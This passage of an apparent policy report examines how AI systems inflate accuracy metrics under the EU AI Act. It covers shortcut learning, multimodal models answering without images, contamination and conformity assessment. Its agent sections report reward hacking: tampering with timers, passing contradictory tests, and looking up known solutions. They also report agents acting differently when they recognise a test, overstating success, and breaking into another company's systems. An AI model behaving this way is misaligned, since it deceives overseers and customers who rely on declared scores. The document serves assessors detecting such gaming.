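| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
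| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 kept 84% of its NEJM score and 96% of its JAMA score without seeing any images. Some of this is legitimate, because the patient's history is real medical evidence, and the clinicians who rated the question sets judged that JAMA's questions were mostly answerable from the text. The result in the last column is harder to justify, because GPT-5 got about 66 of the 175 questions right where guessing would get 35, a gap too large to be luck. The researchers suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses are common, which answers tend to go with which questions, or the questions themselves, many of which are public.

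GPT-5 does make some use of images, since its score on the essential-image questions rose by almost 29 points when it could see them. In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that supported a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But GPT-5 must have followed the new image on at least 35% of the questions. A model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers, and the 83.3% that had been right were now wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

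The models in that study are more than a year old, but a later study found the same pattern. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six sets of questions about images and video. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the visual material was removed. That figure includes lucky guesses, however. One set consists of yes/no questions, on which a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random.

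One of their experiments does not depend on that ratio. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A company could truthfully declare that score for a product that cannot process X-rays. Held-out testing would confirm the score, but an assessor who removed the X-rays would find it unchanged.

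The result depends on how the tester removes the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most categories than when they left the image out without comment. Developers often use the first method to remove questions that need no image, so they may be keeping many that a model can answer from hidden patterns in the text.

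Refusals can make a model seem less reliant on text than it is. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the essential-image questions without images because it often declined to answer. Declining is good behaviour in a clinic when an upload has failed, but an assessor cannot infer from it whether the model relies on the text when an image is present. Developers can also train models to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that reduced how often models answered when images were missing or unrelated, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering when images were blank, but they also began to refuse some valid images. A product with this training could pass a blank-image test even if its answers about real images still came largely from the text.

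Most of the remaining failures in that study involved real images of the right type that came from another case. An assessor can therefore learn more by swapping scans between patients than by deleting them, because the model is less likely to refuse when it receives a plausible image.

### Small perturbations

Engineers most readily test robustness by changing each input slightly and checking that the output stays the same. The changes may be random, such as noise in an image, or adversarial, chosen by an algorithm that searches for the small change most likely to cause a mistake. Formally, a model is robust at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input within some small distance *ε* of *x*. Engineers can run these tests without recruiting new patients or suspecting a shortcut. The tests catch models that rely on something fragile, such as the exact sharpness of an image.

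A model that relies on a large, stable shortcut can pass a noise test more easily than one that uses relevant evidence. Suppose the ruler detector averages the brightness of 2,000 pixels where a ruler would lie, and a sound detector averages 50 pixels along the edge of the mole. Independent random noise equal to 10% of the brightness range in each pixel shifts an average of *k* pixels by about 10% / √*k*, which is 0.2% for the ruler detector and 1.4% for the sound one.

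The ruler detector has an even larger advantage under adversarial changes. If an attacker may alter every pixel by up to *ε*, average brightness changes by at most *ε*. If a ruler is 60% brighter than skin and the detector's cut-off is halfway between, the attacker needs an *ε* of 30%, which anyone would notice. If the sound detector depends on a 4% difference at the edge of the mole, an *ε* of 2% is enough to change its result. A provider could prove mathematically that the ruler detector withstands any change below 30%, even though it misses every melanoma photographed without a ruler.

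Shuffling the answers to a multiple-choice question is a similar test, and Gu and colleagues found that it can also miss a weakness. When they reordered the options without showing the images, GPT-5's score on the essential-image questions fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which suggests that it had partly relied on the order of the options. With images, its score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, so an assessor who ran only this ordinary version would have seen no problem.

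AESIA's robustness guide (2025) recommends a perturbation test for its imaginary complaint-sorting system, because particular keywords might trigger a category. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks that the system's response stays uniform. But if the system relies on one word that appears once, random replacement leaves that word unchanged in 95% of the altered complaints, so the system looks 95% stable. The test could still expose the keyword if someone read the altered complaints that changed category. Among 100 altered versions of one complaint, about five would lose the word and change category, and the reader would see that all five lacked it.

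AESIA also cautions that a test of this kind guarantees stability only around the samples tested. If all the samples came from clinics that include rulers in their photographs, the guarantee does not extend to photographs without rulers.

### Finding a suspect

Subgroup and paired tests work only if somebody already suspects a particular shortcut, such as rulers in the images. Testing at a new site can reveal a problem without such a suspicion, but the provider must then work out whether the cause is a shortcut, a different population or different labels. Removing the relevant evidence from the input shows that clues exist elsewhere in it, but doesn't identify them. Teams have often found the shortcut by looking at the images, as the pneumonia researchers did with the inverted colours, but an assessor who has only test reports cannot do that.

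Explanation methods can suggest which shortcuts to test for. For an image, many of them produce a heat map of the regions that most affected the answer, and for a CV they can rank the words by their effect. AESIA calls the underlying property relevance, and considers assessing it essential to confirm that a system's accuracy is based on the correct factors. If heat maps for the melanoma detector repeatedly highlight rulers, the detector may be using them as a shortcut, and the tester can check this with the paired test.

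A reassuring heat map is weaker evidence. It shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part. The heat map will highlight the chest whether a detector relies on chest tubes or on signs of a collapsed lung. Nor can it pinpoint a difference in contrast, which affects the whole image. AESIA adds that two valid models can assign relevance differently, so an unexpected explanation does not prove a fault either.

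A language model's written explanations are even less dependable. Gu and colleagues found that models gave correct answers while describing features that were not in the image. Some explanations from the text-only model trained on X-ray questions were indistinguishable from the reference answers, although the model received no images. Asadi and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor written reasoning can verify that a model used the visual evidence.

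Some researchers therefore examine the model's internal activity. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses the problem that an answer alone doesn't show whether a model used the image it was given. It compares the model's answers with and without the image, labels the suspicious ones, and tests whether those labels can be recovered from the model's internal representations. The labels are inferred from behaviour and can be wrong, since a model may use the image when it has it and still guess the same answer from the text when it doesn't. An assessor would also need access to the model's internals, which a hospital that buys the finished product will rarely have.

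## Language models and agents that exploit how they are scored

AI agents are usually built on language models and take many actions, such as searching the web or running programs, to pursue a goal. They can therefore sometimes raise their scores by tampering with the test or looking up the answers, which the ruler detector could not do.

Researchers use the term **reward hacking** when a system exploits the signal its developers use to train or test it, and scores highly without doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning can make this more common. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program accepts a cheat, later versions of the model will tend to cheat more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that the Qwen team, which develops language models, found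 some evidence of this in its own training runs. "Cheating" here describes a system's behavior and does not imply intent.

**Contamination**, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, raises the declared score as a leaked exam paper would. **Evaluation awareness**, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, does not raise a score by itself. But a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, which would make the score a less reliable guide to how the product will perform for customers.

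### When a product built on a language model is high-risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Such a model is not high-risk in itself, but a product built on it can be, depending on the product's intended purpose. For example, point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

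In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to examine a typical recruitment product. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A language model from another company performs much of this processing. They classify the product as high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision.

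General assistants are harder to classify because an employer can ask one to rank applicants even if its provider never intended it for hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that turns a general system into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in Article 15.

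Most measurements of reward hacking come from coding, because computers can mark programs automatically. Coding is not an Annex III use, and the rates do not carry over to hiring, which is. The same conditions could arise in hiring, though, if an agent has an automatic score to satisfy and access to something that affects that score. A tool that reads one CV and returns a number has few opportunities to cheat, but an agent that can search the employer's files has more.

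### Reward hacking in software tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were reward hacking on its software tasks. In one case, models including OpenAI's o3 interfered with the clock that timed their programs. Telling a model not to cheat made little difference. METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, put the rate of reward hacking at 80% both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 70% when the instructions prohibited reward hacking by name, and 95% when they asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Since every rate is a multiple of five, each may come from as few as 20 attempts, in which case even the gap between 70% and 95% could be due to chance.

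An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 reward-hacked in all ten runs of one task, as judged by another language model. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding a more situational instruction reduced this to three runs in ten. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the author tested only one task and did the project in a week.

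*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of the doubt about what counts as cheating. It took tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), and altered their automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The models were told to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any flawed test. A model that does so therefore scores zero, and any pass counts as cheating.

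OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. A model might conceivably have read the wrong answer as a correction to the instructions, but that explanation is less plausible for a second version, which kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. The researchers also discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the original, correct repair could pass, so that legitimate solutions would not count as cheating.

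These rates do not give the share of ordinary passes that are false, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution. But they can indicate how much of a score is in doubt. If a system honestly solves a share *h* of the tasks and successfully cheats on a share *c* of the rest, its score is

*M* = *h* + *c*(1 − *h*), so *h* = (*M* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With a score of 80% and a cheating rate of 54%, *h* is only about 57%. This assumes that the system cheats as often on tasks that are possible but too hard for it as on impossible ones. Its actual cheating rate on those hard tasks may be higher or lower.

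Zhong and colleagues also found that cheating rates depend heavily on an agent's instructions and access. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the equivalent SWE-bench tasks they cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's SWE-bench rate further, from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. A declared level therefore applies only to the instructions and access rights under which the provider tested the system, and the cheating rate may change if a customer rewrites the instructions.

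### How to count a run that cheated

By June 2026, cheating had made one leading model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. R&D World gives three estimates, which differ only in how METR counted the runs with detected cheating:

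| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, so a provider that declares an agent's success rate should also declare how it counted cheating runs, although Article 15 does not expressly require this. One limitation of METR's account is that OpenAI had to approve the text because it drew on sensitive information.

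Rogero (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when a task was hard, agents inside AI companies routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete it or to appear to have completed it. OpenAI agents also broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and METR's August 2026 investigation found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how they were scored.

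It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites studies that found they do, with exceptions for particular model families, and one, SpecBench, that found the opposite. Another study found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A provider that tests only easy cases could therefore find no cheating and still sell a product that cheats on difficult ones. Developers have since released newer models, so the rates describe past systems, not products now on sale.

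### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. It consists of 500 real faults from 12 public software projects. Each fault comes with automatic tests, hidden from the model, that a correct repair should pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels it flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

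Faulty tests were part of the trouble. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Others checked for features that were not in the description. The audit covered only problems that a strong model found difficult, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower, but those 82 problems make up about 16% of it. If nobody can solve them from the description alone, a system that does not cheat can score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

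The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Another model checked the strongest examples to make sure GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that it could have learned from the software's release notes but not from the problem.

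The flawed tests lower the score of a system that solves the tasks legitimately, while contamination raises the score of a system that has seen the answers. Both effects vary in size between models, so a reader cannot correct the published figures or even be sure which of two models is better.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Four months later, the coding company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. According to Rogero, the auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an answer during a test is reward hacking, not contamination, but it makes the published score just as misleading.

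A company that tests a hiring tool on a public collection of CVs faces the same difficulty, because it did not train the underlying model and usually cannot find out whether those CVs were in the training data.

### Models that can recognise a test

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agent sessions from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model in an early study of this kind did worse than a simple human baseline.

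*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 records. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025 because the records and questions were different.

Both studies asked the models directly whether a session was a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit on what a model might notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. They also found that how test-like a real session seemed to every other model depended on which model had written it, so some of the apparent skill at spotting tests may be a reaction to writing style.

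The more important issue for a declared metric is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some evidence suggests that models can. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the research to 37 open models, so the concern is not limited to the largest companies' products.

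A hypothetical hiring tool treats 10% of comparable applicants differently in ordinary use but only 2% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An auditor would measure a rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), almost two thirds below the rate in ordinary use. Test recognition probably matters more for measuring fairness and obedience to rules than for measuring skill, since a model can follow a rule only when it recognises a test but cannot acquire an ability just for a test. An auditor can reduce the risk by using real, anonymised applications in the employer's usual format, because made-up ones are easier to recognise.

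### Does Article 15 fit agents?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt argue that Article 15 suits agents badly because accuracy presupposes a fixed standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single allocation is unambiguously correct. The duty to perform consistently does not help much, because testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

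They think that robustness fits agents better because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. However, the technical faults and backup plans in Article 15(4) have little to do with an agent that reaches its goal in a way nobody intended. They conclude that Article 15 largely does not cover such behaviour.

Under the Act's broad meaning of accuracy, achieving the intended purpose, testing does not require a list of correct answers. The purpose of an AI agent that allocates housing help includes following the eligibility rules, staying within the budget and applying any priorities the authority has set. A tester can count the ineligible households that received help, or the identical applications that got different results, without knowing the ideal allocation. On this reading, an agent that copies reference answers is not accurate, even if it scores well.

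Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a duty that *Regulating AI Agents* calls a partial corrective. It is partial because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which may exclude behaviour that emerges unexpectedly in use. Reward hacking is no longer unexpected, though, and ImpossibleBench shows that design choices can reduce it. Gaming that wastes a customer's money without endangering health, safety or fundamental rights would still fall outside Article 9.

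The wider reading looks right about whether a gamed score can breach the law, but the critique is more convincing about detection. Article 15(3) requires a declared metric even when a task has no agreed answers, and providers will be tempted to declare whatever they can count. For a recruitment agent, that might be the share of shortlisted applicants whom recruiters accept. The agent could raise that share by writing more persuasive summaries without finding better applicants.

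### Checks that help

**Fresh private tests** are the most direct protection against contamination. The provider collects cases after the model's training ends and never publishes them. If a hiring tool scores 92% on 500 public CVs and 81% on 500 new ones of similar difficulty, the gap is too large to be luck, and the model has probably seen the public set or something close to it. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. Private tests do not prevent an agent from interfering with the marking program, and they stop being private if the company that runs the model keeps the questions for training.

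Reading **transcripts**, the records of what an agent did, can reveal how it reached a result. When METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models, it ran each one 1,048 times and had another language model rate the runs for cheating. People then read the highest-rated runs, and cheating runs scored zero. Automatic monitors are useful but can miss a lot of cheating. In ImpossibleBench, they detected 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the realistic software repairs. If an agent cheats successfully in 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 65, the other 35 still inflate the score by 3.5 percentage points. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they read 300 and find no cheating, the true rate among unflagged runs is probably below 1%, provided they can recognise cheating.

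The idea behind ImpossibleBench also works outside coding. A tester could ask a recruitment agent to confirm an applicant's qualification when the official register is offline and the certificate is missing. The only honest answer is that the agent cannot confirm it. If the agent reports 30 of 200 such qualifications as confirmed, it invents confirmations in 15% of these cases. Such **tasks with no honest solution** are easy to create and need no reference hiring decisions. They have to be new, however, or they may have appeared in the model's training data.

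**Outcome checks** compare an agent's report with what happened. If the agent states that it contacted an applicant's referees, the tester calls some of them. These checks matter because agents overstate their success. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that found frequent overstatement in records of real coding sessions. When a task's results take months to appear, such as whether a new employee does well, an outcome check before the agent is sold can cover only the intermediate steps.

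### What the system provider needs from the model provider

Punzi and colleagues point out that a company that builds a hiring product on another firm's model remains legally responsible for the whole product. Their compliance checklist for such companies has 488 questions, and many are hard to answer without the model provider's help. The Act entitles the company to the information in Annex XII, which describes, at a high level, the model, its development and the origin of its data. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller documentation in Annex XI, which includes training methods and the reasons for design choices. A voluntary code of practice provides a standard form for model documentation but largely keeps this division between what companies and regulators receive.

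Article 53 does require model providers to give their customers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. A few general warnings might arguably satisfy that, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that customers have limited means to demand more. To know what its own declared metric is worth, a hiring-software company would want more specific information:

- the date on which the training data ends, and whether the data included the public test sets that the company plans to use;
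- the results of any tests for reward hacking and evaluation awareness, on the same version of the model;
- access to complete records of the agent's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning;
- whether the developer penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, because Rogero reports that this can make the reasoning less revealing without ending the cheating;
- a fixed version of the model, or notice before it changes, since an update can make the declared level out of date overnight.

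Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement between the two companies on information, technical access and other assistance. The AI Office may recommend standard terms, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. Without them, a small software company has to negotiate with a much larger supplier that can cite trade secrets.

The 2026 amendment helps companies that adapt a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must then supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system should not become a high-risk one. A company that still adapts such a system for hiring will have to prove its accuracy figure without the provider's help.

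## Judging conformity before sale

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This process is called conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A company can therefore breach the Act with a gamed score before any outsider has a reason to examine the score.

### Can a true figure breach the Act?

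The company that sells the program that always answers "no melanoma" breaches Article 15(1) even though its 99.8% figure is correct. That paragraph requires the system itself to be accurate enough, and accuracy in the Act means performing the task, which a program that finds no cancers doesn't do at any level. The correct figure goes a long way towards meeting the company's duty under Article 15(3) to declare its metrics and levels, but the company may also breach that paragraph, because it calls for "relevant" metrics.

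Two binding articles of the Act are more useful to an authority than Recital 74, which warns against misleading statements but is not binding. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must be "complete, correct and clear" and state the accuracy that users can expect. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". If the ruler detector finds 90% of melanomas in clinic photographs, that figure is a correct test result. If the company then sells the detector for photographs taken at home, the same figure wrongly predicts the accuracy users will get.

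A provider has more room to argue that its system complies when the system does the task badly than when it doesn't do it at all. The Act sets no threshold for deciding whether finding 70% of melanomas is "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that EU product law should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even without standards. They also warn that providers may compare models with one another, as researchers do, instead of asking whether a model is good enough for its use. A company could show that its detector beats three rivals on the same clinic photographs and call that the state of the art, although all four might rely on rulers in the photographs.

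The provider also writes the intended purpose, and can sometimes word it to match what the score measures. The hiring tool that agrees with past recruiters 95% of the time poorly predicts who will do the job well. But if its provider sells it as a tool that ranks applicants "as your recruiters would have", the 95% measures what the customer is buying. The tool still reproduces the recruiters' mistakes and prejudices, but an authority would probably have to challenge them under the Act's rules on risk and data, or under discrimination law, rather than under the accuracy requirement.

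Rewording works less well for the ruler detector. If the company limits the product to clinics that lay rulers beside suspicious moles, the product flags only moles that doctors already suspected. If the company requires a ruler in every photograph, the product flags every mole.

Selective reporting can breach the Act even when the system is accurate enough. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time and its provider tests it on twenty separate sets of 500 cases. The best result should be about 88% by chance alone. If the provider declares 88%, the instructions overstate the accuracy customers can expect, which is a problem under Article 13. The system may still satisfy Article 15(1), because 85% may be an appropriate level.

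If an agent copied the reference answers, the provider has no valid evidence of whether it can perform its task. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the agent performs its task, so this test doesn't meet that requirement.

### Rebutting the presumption of conformity

A provider that follows an accuracy standard cited by the Commission will have a further defence, the presumption of conformity, which affects who has to produce evidence first. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, standards do not replace the legal requirements, and providers remain fully responsible for meeting them. Until the Commission cites an accuracy standard, no presumption of conformity applies to accuracy.

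Someone who suspects gaming should first check whether the presumption of conformity applies. It extends only to requirements that the standard covers, so a provider that follows an accuracy standard is not presumed to meet Article 13 unless the standard also covers that article. A provider that skipped a required test also cannot claim the presumption for what that test covers.

If the presumption applies, rebutting it requires evidence about the particular system. Suppose a company declares that its detector finds 90% of melanomas. An assessor collects 40 confirmed melanomas photographed at home, and the detector finds 28. A detector that finds 90% of such melanomas would find 28 or fewer in less than one in 2,000 such tests. If the detector found 33, the evidence would be much weaker, because a detector that finds 90% would find 33 or fewer in about one test in ten.

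Finding 28 of 40 disproves the declared level for home use. To establish a breach of Article 15(1), the authority would also have to show that 70% is too low for a product of this kind, and no threshold has been set. The authority could compare the detector with dermatologists or rival products on the same photographs. No court has yet decided how much evidence rebuts the presumption under the Act.

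### Which systems an outsider assesses

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The EU AI Act's *Article 43* page shows the wording before and after the 2026 amendment. The current rules are as follows:

| System | Procedure | Does a notified body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including hiring, education and border control | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
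| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Biometrics, if standards and common specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Usually |
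| Systems covered by both Section A and Annex III | The product law's own procedure | Usually |

Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas therefore assess their own systems. A notified body never checks the hiring tool, even if no accuracy standard exists or the provider ignores the standard. Medical device law usually does require that check for a melanoma app.

Biometric systems face more outside scrutiny because there is no accuracy standard. A company selling a system that infers emotions from faces can choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself, only once there are standards or common specifications for it to follow. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. That authority will need people who can test such systems, and *Regulating AI Agents*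 argues that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amendment, a manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI component keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Such a manufacturer therefore cannot use the option until there are standards or common specifications for accuracy and robustness.

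The amendment also makes the EU's AI Office responsible for some assessments before sale, but only where Article 43 already requires outside assessment. These assessments cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, at the provider's expense. A hiring agent from a major model developer would still go through internal control.

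### Internal control

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own conformity, and nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the product goes on sale. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

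Self-assessment still has value, because the provider has the data, the model and the people who built it, and so is better placed than any outsider to find a shortcut. An honest provider might well find one, but a provider that finds one late must choose between delaying the product and deciding that its existing tests are enough. A provider that has knowingly declared the best of twenty results will learn nothing new from a self-assessment.

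A provider can also complete a long checklist without checking whether its system is gaming the metric. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) directs readers to check whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider used high-quality datasets. The maker of the ruler detector could answer yes to both in good faith. Schnitzer and colleagues found that most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern processes and documentation, so a provider could spend much of its time on paperwork.

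Technical checks can have the same weakness. The only check Buscemi and colleagues list under accuracy is calibration, which measures how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The marker reader described earlier was right on 95% of one hospital's scans, so if it reported 95% confidence in every answer, its calibration on those scans would be perfect.

### What a notified body can do

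A notified body examines the same kind of documentation but can also question it. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a provider declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, although the provider still chooses the body.

The body can then obtain evidence in several ways:

- **Data.** Where relevant and necessary for its work, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
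- **Further tests.** It may require more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
- **The model.** It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and makes a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies.

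An assessor with access to the data could discover the metal marker by counting the scans that show it, because it appears on nearly all the diseased scans and few of the healthy ones. But an assessor who checks only the number of patients, their ages and the diagnoses would find a large, well-balanced dataset. The data also come from the provider's own sources, so they may contain no scans from hospitals that don't use the marker.

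For that reason, the power to require further tests is probably the most useful against a shortcut. The body could ask the melanoma company for results on 200 confirmed cancers photographed at home, or for pairs of photographs with and without a ruler. It can run either test without the model's parameters, by giving the product photographs and recording its answers. The strict conditions on model access therefore matter less for these tests than for methods that examine a model's internal activity. For those methods, a provider that built its product on another company's model may have no parameters to hand over.

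The harder problem is that a model can score well in the provider's tests by relying on a shortcut. The notified body must run its own tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and an assessor who doesn't ask where the scans came from might accept 95% accuracy on 1,000 scans. If a standard required a test at a new site, the assessor would notice if the result was missing, even without suspecting a problem.

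Notified bodies also need cases to test with. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, calls for access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented datasets for additional testing. A body that kept a private collection of photographs of confirmed melanomas could use it to test every detector it assessed. That would provide some of the benefits of the missing EU benchmark, as long as no provider saw them.

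Small exaggerations would still take a lot of testing to catch. A body would need about 1,000 fresh cases to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a system declared to be 88% accurate is really 85% accurate. Reading the provider's test records is much less work for catching that kind of gaming.

If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A provider whose detector relies on rulers might therefore have to correct the cause rather than just add a warning to the instructions. The provider must also tell the body about later changes that could affect compliance.

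Medical devices and other products under Section A do not go through all of Annex VII, but the notified body's powers over data, tests and models apply to them, as does the retraining rule. The 2026 amendment extended to them the assessment of the quality management system and the surveillance that follows it, including visits to the provider's premises and periodic audits. During an audit, the notified body may run additional tests on systems that hold a certificate issued under Annex VII. Medical devices are certified under medical device law instead, so it is not entirely clear how far this testing power applies to them.

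The amendment also addresses whether assessors know enough about the technology, by requiring countries to use a list of codes for types of AI when they designate notified bodies. Systems that process images have one code, generative AI has another, and agents come under a code for emerging technologies. A body that is good at checking systems that read scans may have little experience of reading an agent's records. Bodies already designated under product laws can assess AI systems under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to the products they assess.

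### Records that could expose gaming

The remaining provisions apply whichever procedure a provider follows. The amendment did not change Article 9, Article 13 or Annex IV, although it changed some related rules.

A system can still pass by luck when the provider sets the threshold in advance, as Article 9(8) requires. Suppose the provider of the 85% system sets a threshold of 87% and tests on 500 cases. The system has about an 11% chance of passing. If the provider can try twenty separate test sets, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 90%. The threshold therefore protects against selective reporting only if the provider also fixes the test set in advance or discloses every attempt.

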